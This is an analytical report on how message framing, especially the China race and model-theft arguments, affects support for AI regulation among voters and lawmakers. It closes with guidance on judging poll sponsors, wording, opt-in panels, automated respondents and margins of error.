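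Support for particular protections rose by 5 to 7 points in California after people got more information about them, for example from 81 to 86 percent for privacy protection and from 73 to 80 percent for civil rights protections. TechEquity, the advocacy group that commissioned the study, adds in its own version, the *2025 California AI Compass* (2025), that people want protection from AI's harms "even if it is done at the expense of winning a geopolitical competition". TechEquity presents this claim as background to its survey, and it is not a result of the message test.

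The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that researches how to communicate about social issues, partly disagrees that blame works. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends that advocates move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harms, and instead explain how developers can design AI transparently so that it reduces bias and serves the public. The research included 8,255 people across the US. A group of experts and partner organisations helped FrameWorks choose the metaphors, values and issue frames to test, according to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026).

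The two pieces of advice may suit different purposes. FrameWorks wants people to understand that others make choices about how AI works, and a story with an all-powerful corporate villain can leave them feeling that nothing can be done. Diffusion.Au wants to build a political majority for regulation, and it advises starting with a hopeful vision before naming the billionaires. Both warn against treating harm as inevitable. They disagree about the villain, and an American advocate has some reason to trust FrameWorks more on this because its participants were American. But FrameWorks tested ideas about bias and the public good, which are quite different from the theft of AI models by a foreign state.

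### A British test that mentions China

Like the 2018 American experiment, Diffusion.Au's British survey included a randomised test of China wording. One group rated how much it mattered to them that the UK should build its own AI capabilities. A second group's question ended with "rather than relying on technologies from the United States?" and a third group's with "before China does?"

| Wording | Extremely important | Very important | Moderately important | Slightly important | Not very important at all | Not sure |
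|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 25% | 28% | 20% | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| Mentions the US | 34% | 29% | 19% | 7% | 5% | 7% |
| Mentions China | 32% | 23% | 18% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

Diffusion.Au reports that the share of people choosing one of the top two answers was 10 points higher with the US frame than with the neutral wording, but only 2 points higher with the China frame. It interprets this as the US frame motivating people and the China frame polarising them, because both "extremely important" and "not very important at all" answers rose when the question mentioned China.

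The China framing made some people feel more strongly, but the evidence that it put others off is weak. Diffusion.Au gives a margin of error of 2.7 points for its full sample. For a comparison of two of the three groups, the margin is roughly 6 or 7 points for percentages near 50, and somewhat less for very small ones. The 10-point American effect is well outside that margin, and the 7-point rise in "extremely important" for China is just outside it. The 3-point rise in the share who consider British AI unimportant could easily be chance.

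The same caution applies to voters for particular parties. Among people who had voted in 2024 for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, the China wording raised the share choosing the top two answers from 50 to 70 percent. Among Green voters the share fell from 39 to 31 percent, and Diffusion.Au warns that mentioning the wrong competitor to the wrong audience "backfires". But only about 6 percent of the sample had voted Green, which would leave around 55 Green voters in each of the three groups, so the 8-point fall is very weak evidence. The rise among Reform voters is based on about twice as many people and is large enough to take seriously. It also fits the American pattern, in which the political right responds more to foreign threats.

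The phrase "before China does" also has an odd premise, since China already has its own AI industry. Respondents who knew that might have wondered what the phrase meant, which might have affected their answers.

For someone concerned with AI rules, the larger problem is that the question measured whether Britons want home-grown AI. A person could want that and also want strict rules, or want it so badly that they would drop the rules. Diffusion.Au also asked respondents neutral, American and Chinese versions of a question about regulation, which is much closer to what a campaigner needs, but its advice about the China frame rests on the question about British capabilities.

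In a parallel US study, Diffusion.Au found that invoking China made working-class populists notably more supportive of investment in American AI but put off free-market business voters. The business voters' reaction suggests that they dislike rules for reasons of their own and don't need China to persuade them, even though they argue for light regulation most often and so might seem the natural audience for the race argument. Like the 2018 experiment, in which the nationalist message had no measurable effect, this study measured support for investment.

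### The case against testing messages at all

Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public "to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". He says lobbyists and politicians then spread those messages, helped by companies that want rules to hobble their competitors. He compares this with fear of nuclear power, which he says oil companies encouraged for years and which led to more air pollution, more carbon emissions and millions of early deaths. As an example from AI, he argues that the public believes data centres are far worse for the environment than they are.

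The other side tests messages too, so any charge that message research is propaganda would apply to both sides. In 2024, America's New Majority Project measured how much the threat of China weakened support for limits on AI. Diffusion.Au cites a 2025 report in which the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, advised communicators to present AI through practical uses such as appointment scheduling, because experience with AI makes people more positive about it.

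That reply doesn't address Ng's point about sincerity. Engagious planned to start with people's present worries, use the credibility gained to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend leading with jobs and children partly to win rules that also protect against extinction. They say this openly and argue that testing before release, outside audits and liability would guard against both small and large harms. They also admit that such a campaign might get no further than parental controls for chatbots.

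This shows a practical drawback of choosing an argument because it tests well, since each argument tends to lead to its own remedy. A campaign about artists' work leads towards payment for artists, and one about children towards age limits. A campaign about China can lead to chip export bans that place no requirements on American developers. An advocate who wants security rules therefore has a reason to use the theft argument largely apart from its score, because security rules are its natural remedy. Ng's complaint has force against advocates who use the theft argument without believing that theft is a serious danger, and much less against those who do believe it.

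### Which comparisons exist

The table lists the kinds of message that each study put in front of people and what it asked them to judge.

| Study | Catastrophe | Misuse | Accountability | China | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Which messages are most and least compelling |
| Social Change Lab | Yes | Warfare | Not reported | Not reported | Willingness to act |
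| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Not separately | No | No | Concern about AI's risks |
| Engagious | Yes | Yes | In part | Only through chip exports | Reactions to a whole script |
| Diffusion.Au, messages | Yes | No | Yes | No | Persuasiveness, 0 to 100 |
| Diffusion.Au, wording | No | No | No | Yes | Importance of British AI |

The Seismic and Social Change Lab tests both compared extinction messages directly with messages about everyday harms, and the extinction messages did worse in both. In Britain, a long-term safety message did modestly worse than accountability messages. British research also compared a China wording with a neutral wording and an American one. The 2018 experiment compared a message about China's progress with warnings about an arms race, but measured only views on military spending and cooperation with China. None of these studies compared the race argument or the theft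 argument with an accountability message or with a warning about jobs or children, and none measured support for security rules after a China message.

Anyone who wants those comparisons has to build them from separate studies. A jobs message beat an extinction message in one test, and extinction and China messages both did little in another, but these results don't show that the jobs message would beat the China message. In the first test people chose which message was more compelling, while in the second they said whether the US should spend more on military AI, and a message can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

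Diffusion.Au says that its messaging about dependence on America outperforms its long-term message about AI risk, but it measured the two on different scales within a single survey. The evidence for the first is a 10-point rise in the share of people who consider British AI important, and the evidence for the second is a slider rating of a recorded speech. Daniel Stone, the organisation's director, writes in its *UK AI Compass* that the report is a snapshot and "not a verdict".

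The studies also differ in ways that could reverse a ranking. Britain depends on American technology, so naming the US could stir resentment among British respondents that has no equivalent among Americans. Each study also used its own messages, and the therapist sentence in the Seismic test shows how much one poor sentence can matter. The China argument's standing could change with the next theft case or trade deal, as the Hugging Face incident seems to have changed how conservatives responded to catastrophe messages within a few weeks.

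## Whether results from voters carry over to lawmakers

Mahmood made the theft argument to a House committee, and a campaign for security rules would also make it mostly to members of Congress, their staff and administration officials. The polls and experiments described so far surveyed ordinary adults. Lawmakers sit through briefings on Chinese AI, hear from company lobbyists and answer to party leaders, and they have to support a rule in public rather than in an anonymous survey. Those differences could make the China argument more or less persuasive to them. The evidence on officials consists of a few public decisions, one field experiment and a small survey, and none of it tests the theft argument directly.

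### The testing order of 2026

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, 2026, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, according to Lawfare. Trump told reporters that the US was "leading China" and that he didn't want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). He also said the order "could have been a blocker" (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026).

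The draft was mild. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for companies to share new models with the government before public release. Trump signed a slimmer version on June 2, without a ceremony. Sheehan notes that the testing period had shrunk from 90 days before release to 30. According to Fortune (2026), the White House stressed that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models."

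Sheehan concludes that opponents used competition with China to block the first draft and will use it against any attempt to strengthen the order. Trump gave China as his reason, but that doesn't prove it was the cause. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, played a key role in lobbying the president not to sign. Lobbying better explains the timing, because the state of the race with China can't have changed much between Wednesday's invitations and Thursday's cancellation. But the lobbyists may have persuaded Trump by telling him that testing would help China.

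A long wait before release could shrink the country's lead and would also reduce a company's sales, so either concern could explain the cut from 90 days to 30. The race argument didn't defeat the measure, but it may have delayed it by 12 days and shortened its testing period. Those effects are modest, though the programme was voluntary and placed few demands on companies. Voters in the trade-off polls mostly chose caution, but none of those polls covered a choice as small as this one.

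### The argument in Congress

The race argument had failed in the Senate a year earlier. Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill originally included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have denied states that passed such laws access to $500 million in federal funding. The Senate Commerce Committee promoted a revised version in a paper, under the heading "Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race", and warned that America was at serious risk of ceding its dominance to China unless Congress acted soon.

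The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI regulation. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that state attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors had publicly opposed it. In their April 2025 poll, 58 percent of Americans, including 54 percent of Republicans, wanted the government to regulate AI strictly.

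Senators ended up on the same side as the public, but Eichen and colleagues don't claim to know why. A senator could accept the China argument and still object to Washington overriding state law. The vote was also lopsided and came in the final hours before a huge bill passed, so it is weak evidence of what each senator thought of any one argument. It does show that an appeal to China, made by the committee in charge of the subject, could not save an unpopular provision. In December, Trump used the same appeal to justify acting against state AI laws by executive order, which didn't need the Senate's votes.

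Officials kept warning about China in 2026. In April the House China committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". In June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, and two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the contest. *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on the website of Senator Jim Banks' office, quotes both men.

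Members of Congress have also heard the opposite case. At the April hearing, Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, testified that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through many sectors of the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Her testimony matches Lohn's doubt about whether the two countries are in the same race.

### An experiment with state legislators

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, ran a preregistered experiment on lawmakers, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office to one of six messages. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information and a fact sheet, and the control emails only introduced the organisation. The emails also emphasised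 either technological competition or the ethics of AI. One story was about growing competition between the US and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

Schiff and Schiff counted how many offices clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar. Engagement was 34 percent higher for stories and 28 percent higher for expert information than in the control group. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 control offices had responded, 34 percent more would be about 13 in 100. The competition emails did no better than the ethics emails, and Schiff and Schiff (2024) add that this was true of both parties.

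The result counts against the idea that lawmakers pay attention to AI mainly when someone mentions a foreign rival, at least among state legislators in late 2021. That was a year before ChatGPT, and state legislators don't handle export controls or protect laboratories from spies. Members of Congress who handle those issues might respond more to China.

A click is also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. She might open a link about China because she is worried or because she disagrees, and an aide may have clicked for her. Greater interest also doesn't guarantee more support for the advocate's position. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that narrative messages could undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. The competition emails didn't argue for security rules or against regulation, so the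 experiment compares two topics rather than the race and theft arguments.

### What legislators said about regulation

After the experiment, the same researchers and a colleague invited the legislators to take a survey. The legislators answered in late 2021 and early 2022, and *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) reported the results in January 2026. Only 129 took part, about 2 percent of those invited, and they came from 44 states. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

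Sixty-five percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy-three percent considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern rather than easy to address. These views resemble the public's caution, but the parties disagreed on what form regulation should take.

| Preferred approach | Democratic legislators | Republican legislators |
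|---|---|---|
| Formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Government oversight and incentives without formal regulation | 33% | 53% |
| Companies regulate themselves | Not reported | 8% |

Ninety-one percent of Republican legislators wanted some government role, but most of them wanted it to stop short of formal rules. That is a problem for the theft argument, which leads naturally to a binding standard. In the 2025 poll of the public, 54 percent of Republicans favoured strict regulation, 16 points more than the 38 percent among the legislators, but that poll did not offer a milder option. The legislators' figure also has a margin of error of about 10 points, because the sample included only about 84 Republicans.

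Legislators in the survey had to choose whether it was more pressing to keep the US the global leader in AI or to make AI respect human rights and ethical values. Jacobson and colleagues included this question with 11 others in a principal component analysis, which looks for a few dimensions underlying many answers. A single dimension, running from innovation to ethics, regulation and careful management, accounted for more than half of the variation. A legislator's party had little to do with their position on it. Several questions were worded to force a choice between the two ends, so part of the pattern comes from the survey itself. Still, legislators often have to make such choices, whereas adults in the 2018 experiment could want both military AI and cooperation with China because they were not made to choose.

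Legislators also ranked whom policymakers should listen to about AI. Republicans placed private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On security and economic competitiveness, both parties on average placed academics third out of seven. So who makes an argument may matter as much as the argument itself, because a Republican lawmaker is likely to hear about China from a company that would have to comply with the rule.

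### The industry's paid campaigns

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, with close ties to OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, doesn't have to disclose its donors and buys ads promoting the industry's legislative agenda, above all federal instead of state regulation (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). By August 2026 it had about $50 million in cash and was planning a campaign on data centres that would begin in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin (Axios, *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, 2026).

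These groups do not always lead with China. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reported that in May 2026 they were selling voters on AI's economic upside. Another group in Leading the Future's network paid for an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress in Texas. CNN reported that the ad referred to "promoting American technology investment" in the race to beat China and never mentioned AI directly. Even if the ad won Gober votes, those voters would not have endorsed any particular AI policy.

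Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a November 2026 investigation, found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to share links to articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. It traced the links to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that declined to comment. One post carried an ad label and named Build American AI, but most posts didn't disclose a sponsor, so the evidence doesn't show that Build American AI paid for the rest. Common themes included attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" and support for the administration's line on China and chips. One article, titled "Trump's latest move to ensure American AI dominance", praised the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

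There appears to be no published test of whether these ads or posts changed opinion. Political campaigns often test ads privately on randomly assigned viewers. These groups can afford to do the same, but outsiders can't tell whether they did or what they learned. Urban Legend reportedly pays influencers by the click or action, which, like the Schiffs' emails, measures interest rather than a change of mind. Leading the Future had more success in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones, but that doesn't prove its messages changed opinion, since a super PAC can back candidates who were going to win anyway. Paying for a message shows only that someone in the campaign expected it to work or liked how it sounded.

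### Persuaded by China, or citing it

Officials may respond to arguments about China more than voters do, because they hear more about the country and feel responsible for national security. Or they may hold their positions for other reasons, such as pressure from companies or dislike of regulation, and cite China because that reason sounds better in public.

Some evidence suggests that lawmakers are especially sensitive to China. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff found that events and indicators of social and ethical problems received minimal attention in the emerging US policy agenda on AI, compared with economic and geopolitical ones. Officials have also acted on their concern about China with export controls, which cost American chip makers sales. But an agenda can emphasize geopolitics because officials care about it or because lobbyists talk to them about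 it.

The H200 article is a better clue that China is used as a justification, since its title invoked American dominance to defend selling advanced chips to China. Someone motivated by fear of China would more likely oppose the sale. But the article's sponsor is unknown, and Trump's record is mixed, since his Commerce Department later moved to stop China from accessing American chips through data centres abroad.

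Jacobson and colleagues also give a well-documented example of lawmakers changing their argument while pursuing the same bill. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing defendants before trial. A bail industry group whose business the software threatened was central to drafting the bill. Supporters first warned of racial bias, then switched to transparency when colleagues objected. The bill passed unanimously after its sponsors dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias. Supporters switched arguments to win votes, but the switch also changed the law. Security rules promoted as a way to beat China could lose provisions in the same way if lawmakers remove whatever doesn't seem to hurt China.

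Cases where concern about China conflicts with an official's other interests would help show whether the official is sincere about China or responding to lobbying. A Republican senator who cites China in opposing AI rules, but also votes for chip controls that a home-state company dislikes, is probably sincere, while one who cites China only when it supports the industry's position probably isn't. Comparing dates would also help show whether officials change position after news about Chinese AI or after meetings with lobbyists. The timing of Trump's cancelled signing fits the lobbying explanation better, but that is a single decision by one official.

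Adam Zelizer briefed randomly chosen state legislators on pending bills and found that they became more likely to cosponsor them, according to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Researchers could run a similar experiment in Congress, briefing some offices on a security bill using the theft argument and others on the same bill without mentioning China, then tracking cosponsorship and public statements. If the argument persuades members, those whose offices heard it should be more likely to cosponsor. If it mainly gives them a justification, they should mention China more often but cosponsor at the same rate as the others. Testing both versions on a sample of voters would show whether officials respond more than voters do.

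Zelizer's briefings also influenced legislators who shared an office with those he had briefed, so researchers would have to assign each group of connected offices to a single version. Congress is also small. Even if all 535 members took part, two groups of about 267 could differ by 5 percentage points through chance when one member in ten cosponsors, and by 8 or 9 when half do. State legislatures have more than 7,000 members but consider fewer bills on national security.

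Voters can also affect lawmakers indirectly. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that state legislators respond to constituents and national politicians when setting priorities, and most strongly to politically engaged partisans in their states. The race argument could therefore influence a legislator who doesn't believe it, through the president or activists who do. In the Engagious dial tests, though, most conservative men who feared that China wouldn't regulate itself wanted a binding treaty, so a lawmaker who follows the party's voters on China would not necessarily oppose AI rules.

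## How to judge these polls and design a better test

Readers can spot most faults in a poll about China and AI by reading the questionnaire and methods note as well as the press release. Six checks catch most of these faults. Each fault tends to push results in a particular direction, so a reader can often guess whether the true figure is higher or lower than the published one.

| What to check | Sign of trouble | Likely push on a result about China and AI |
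|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The sponsor campaigns on the issue | Towards the sponsor's policy, whether that is rules or speed |
| How the pollster recruited people | An opt-in panel, no named supplier, odd results among the young | Towards "yes" on single proposals and towards an even split on forced choices |
| Exact wording | Agree/disagree statements, arguments from one side only | Towards the statement or the more attractive option |
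| Question order | Questions about threats just before the question about policy | Towards whatever seems to answer the threat: speed after China, rules after bioweapons |
| What the sponsor left out | No full questionnaire, no group sizes, a "majority" without a figure | Towards the findings the sponsor liked |
| Whether AI matters to respondents | No question about priorities | Towards overestimating how many votes the issue could move |

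### Sponsors and missing results

When a poll's sponsor has an interest in the result, the questions deserve a close reading, but the poll is seldom worth discarding for that reason alone. Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute "to advocate for ethical oversight of AI", according to the institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*. In June 2026 it found 56 percent of likely voters more concerned than excited about AI and 18 percent more excited. In the same month Pew Research Center (2026), a neutral organisation, found a more lopsided balance, with 52 percent of adults more concerned and 9 percent more excited. The answer options differed. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited (37 percent did), while the institute offered "totally neutral" (19 percent chose it). Even so, there is no sign in this comparison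 that the institute's poll inflated public worry.

Selective publication is harder to spot than a loaded question. Suppose a sponsor runs ten polls on one rule, true support is 60 percent every time, and each poll has a margin of error of 4.2 points. By chance alone, the highest of the ten results will be about 63 percent on average, and the sponsor could report only that poll in a press release without saying anything false.

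These polls would be easier to judge if pollsters disclosed more about their methods. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, asks them to state whether they drew a sample at random or from volunteers. The AI Policy Institute publishes its questions and names its supplier, Cint, but doesn't disclose how many people failed its attention checks or how much less weight it gave their answers. The lack of a figure for Change Research's majority is a bigger problem.

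### Wording and order

*How you word a poll question can have a large impact* (Morris 2026) reports a March 2026 poll in which 76 percent of Americans supported a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants, but only 45 percent supported "amnesty" for essentially the same people. An equivalent pair for AI might be "safety standards" and "red tape". The gap for AI could be smaller, because the immigration debate has had decades to acquire loaded words, or larger, because fewer people have a settled opinion about AI.

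The agree/disagree format also pushes people toward agreeing, an effect political scientists often overlook, according to *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity*. This may have inflated support for human control in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, which measured that support with three agree/disagree statements. One statement combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should deal with it, so anyone who accepted only one had no accurate answer.

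A pollster can measure how much a statement's wording pushes people to agree by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement. If 84 percent of one half agree that Congress should address the risk, and 30 percent of the other half agree that Congress should leave it alone, then 70 percent of the second half did not agree with leaving it alone. A fair estimate of support is the midpoint between 84 and 70, or 77 percent. The same test would work on "The US must stay ahead of China in AI", which invites agreement just as much.

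Earlier questions also affect how respondents interpret later ones. The June question on cybersecurity requirements for AI developers did not name China, but in the AI Policy Institute's published order it came directly after a question about keeping AI technology from "China, Russia, and other adversary nations". Respondents who saw that order probably had China in mind. The 70 percent support is therefore better evidence about the theft argument than the wording alone suggests, but worse evidence about what voters would think of the requirement on its own.

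### Careless, dishonest and automated respondents

Opt-in panels pay people a little for each survey, which attracts some who click through as fast as they can. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 11,114 people, conducted in November 2024 through a marketplace owned by Cint, the AI Policy Institute's supplier. Pew asked whether they used a social media platform that it had made up, had received payments from an agency that closed in 1920, had visited the International Space Station, or had served on a type of icebreaker of which only two ever existed. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one of these questions, and one in ten claimed to have been to the space station.

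These respondents distort polls in two ways. Some say yes to nearly everything, and 7 percent of the sample answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. An earlier Pew study found that 8 percent of respondents on opt-in panels did much the same, compared with 1 to 2 percent on panels recruited at random. Others pick answers near the top of the list. On 13 questions where Pew randomised the answer order, listing an answer first raised its share by an average of 7 points, and by 11 points among people who said they were under 30. When Pew removed everyone who had failed a trap question, the overall average effect fell to 3 points.

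In the June 2026 poll, the effect of careless respondents picking the first answer depends on the question. The published results list "support" before "oppose", so these respondents would have raised support for single proposals. All five questions that set oversight against a lighter approach list the lighter approach first, so these respondents would have made oversight look less popular. The question that sets keeping AI from America's enemies against letting developers innovate lists keeping AI from enemies first. This assumes that respondents saw the answers in the printed order. The institute describes its ordering as neutral but does not say whether it rotated the answers, as Pew does.

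People who answer carelessly also tend to claim to be young, perhaps because researchers want young respondents, so the claim gets them into more surveys. This casts some doubt on polls in which voters under 35 seem lukewarm about security measures. Random answers to a two-way question split about evenly, and the under-35s split 43 to 41 on restricting chip sales. But some of the age gap is probably real, because a similar one appeared in the May 2026 Fox News poll, in which 744 of the 1,002 voters spoke with live interviewers.

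Screening respondents helps only partly. Mercer found that trap questions and a commercial screening service improved the data somewhat, while matching people to voter records made it slightly worse by removing honest people who would not give their names and addresses. Cruz et al., in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, reanalysed data in which the most educated respondents seemed most likely to agree with anything, the reverse of what decades of research had found. They traced the pattern to inattentive and fraudulent respondents and concluded that attention checks alone do not solve the problem. The AI Policy Institute's main safeguard was to give less weight to people who failed attention checks.

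Researchers disagree about how many survey respondents are now AI programs. Andrew Gordon, who works for the survey company Prolific, and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They flagged 11 to 16 percent of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk as automated, and 1 percent or fewer on each of the other platforms. Another 2026 study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that 6 to 41 percent of participants on each platform failed its tests, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person.

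Prolific paid for the study with the reassuring result. In a trial, the company's detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. But Prolific has not let outsiders examine the detector, a complaint the political scientist Sean Westwood made to Retraction Watch in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Part of the disagreement may be about what to count. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who ask a chatbot for help with an answer, programs that fill in a survey when someone gives them the link, and programs that hold panel accounts and answer by themselves. They argue that nobody has shown the third happening on a large scale. One of the letter's five signatories works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

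For a poll on China and AI, careless human answers are a better-documented danger than automated ones. Gordon and colleagues found that the quality of human answers varied far more between platforms than the number of automated answers did, and that marketplaces, which combine many companies' panels, did worst. Cint is a marketplace, and in *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk at AAPOR's annual conference, the experienced pollster Langer (2026) complained that it lists hundreds of panels with no visible details of how they recruit people.

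A poll can also mislead when its respondents answer honestly but don't represent the public. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares two American samples that answered the same questions about AI in late 2024, one from Prolific and one that Ipsos and other panel companies had balanced on more characteristics. Fifty-seven percent of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66 percent of the other sample. Prolific respondents were more liberal, and 64 percent of them had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29 percent of the others. They also saw AI as less threatening, which the measured demographic differences did not explain. A message test on such a panel could therefore misjudge a message about catastrophe, and the pollster could not fix that by weighting for age and education alone.

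### What the margin of error covers

For a random sample and a result near 50 percent, the usual 95 percent margin of error is 0.98 divided by the square root of the sample size. That gives 3.1 points for the 1,007 people in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, but the institute reported 4.2. Weighting probably accounts for the difference, because estimates are less precise when the pollster counts some people several times as heavily as others.

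The design effect measures this loss. It is the square of the ratio between the two margins, (4.2 ÷ 3.09)², or about 1.85. Dividing 1,007 by 1.85 shows that the poll is at best as precise as a random sample of about 544 people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center publishes its design effect, so its polls can be used to check the method. Its summer 2026 AI survey had 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67. The formula gives a margin of 3.49 points, and Annenberg reports 3.48.

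A smaller stated margin of error does not always mean a better poll, because some margins leave out the precision lost to weighting. Fox News weights its results, but the ±3 points it reports for 1,002 voters is the figure for an unweighted random sample. A bigger sample does not guarantee more precision either. An earlier AI Policy Institute poll of 1,481 voters had a margin of ±5.0 points, which implies an effective sample of about 384.

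For the roughly 339 Republicans in the June poll, the margin of error would be 5.3 points in a random sample, and the same design effect raises it to about 7.2. The margin for the roughly 350 Democrats is nearly the same. A gap between the parties includes the error of both groups, so it has to reach about 9 or 10 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The table applies this threshold to the party gaps in the institute's two June polls, assuming that the second poll, which covered the three chip bills, had the same design effect as the first.

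| Proposal | Republican lead | Lead needed to rule out chance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act | 18 | 9 | Clear |
| Export controls on AI software and hardware | 11 | 10 | Just clear |
| Chip Security Act | 11 | 10 | Just clear |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | 9 | 9 | In doubt |
| Government tests for national security risks | 9 | 10 | In doubt |
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | 6 | 9 | In doubt |
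| Formal safety review | 2 | 10 | No evidence of a gap |
| Safety standards shared with other countries | −6 | 10 | In doubt |

The two gaps that barely exceed the margin of error deserve less confidence than the table suggests, because with eight gaps there is a fair chance that one will exceed it by luck. The evidence on export limits is stronger because it comes from more than one poll. Republican support was higher in all four of the institute's general polls, by an average of nearly 10 points, and averaging four polls roughly halves the margin of error. The party gap on national security testing has no such support. Campaigners who say that Republicans like it more than Democrats do may be right, but this poll can't establish it.

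The same arithmetic applies to change over time. If two polls each have a margin of error of 4.2 points, their results have to differ by about 6 points before the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

These margins don't cover the bias of an opt-in panel. They measure the error from drawing an unusual set of people by chance. Volunteers already differ from everyone else, so polling 10,000 of them instead of 1,000 would shrink the margin without making them more typical. Langer reminded the conference that this is why AAPOR has called it misleading to report a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample. AAPOR's current code allows a measure of precision only if the pollster explains in detail the statistical model behind it. The difference between 57 and 66 percent in the Prolific comparison is more than twice what two random samples of those sizes would normally produce.

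The AI Policy Institute answers this worry with a 2023 check in which YouGov asked some of the institute's questions again, with the same wording, and got similar results. That is useful evidence that Cint's respondents are not wildly unusual among people who take online surveys. But YouGov also relies on volunteers, so the check can't show whether both panels differ from the public in the same way. YouGov also apologised for a survey that found young Britons were going back to church, after it identified fraudulent respondents in the data. They were concentrated in the groups the study emphasised and had moved the main result by a few points.

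### Opinions that move easily and move back

AI matters less to most voters than the headlines about these polls suggest. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted in late May and early June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI would likely make humanity extinct, but 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Among those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten did not put AI in their top two.

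That survey came before the Hugging Face incident and the autumn's argument about slowing AI down, and the share may have grown since. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 74 percent expected AI to become a more important political issue. Still, a voter who supports security rules but votes on prices and immigration gives a member of Congress little reason to fear opposing those rules. The same is true of a voter who wants to beat China in AI.

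People also change their minds more easily about things they have thought about less, so a short message about AI can change their survey answers a lot. Political scientists have tested whether such changes would survive a real campaign, though on other subjects. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people arguments about limits on urban growth and about a rally by a hate group. A strong argument changed opinion when people heard it alone, but a strong argument from the other side largely cancelled it out. Weak arguments had little effect in either case.

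In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), the same researchers separated the competing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to the last message they had heard, because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but people who had thought carefully about the first message tended to keep their opinion. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Alan Gerber, James Gimpel and colleagues randomised when and where a candidate for governor of Texas ran his advertisements. The ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week.

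Political messages typically have small effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people, and the ads moved vote choice by less than 1 percentage point on average. Opinions of presidential candidates are hard to change because voters already know them well. Longer arguments about less familiar policies can have larger effects. Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) found that newspaper opinion pieces moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale and that an effect remained a month later. The pieces also persuaded a sample of elites, though slightly less than they persuaded the general public.

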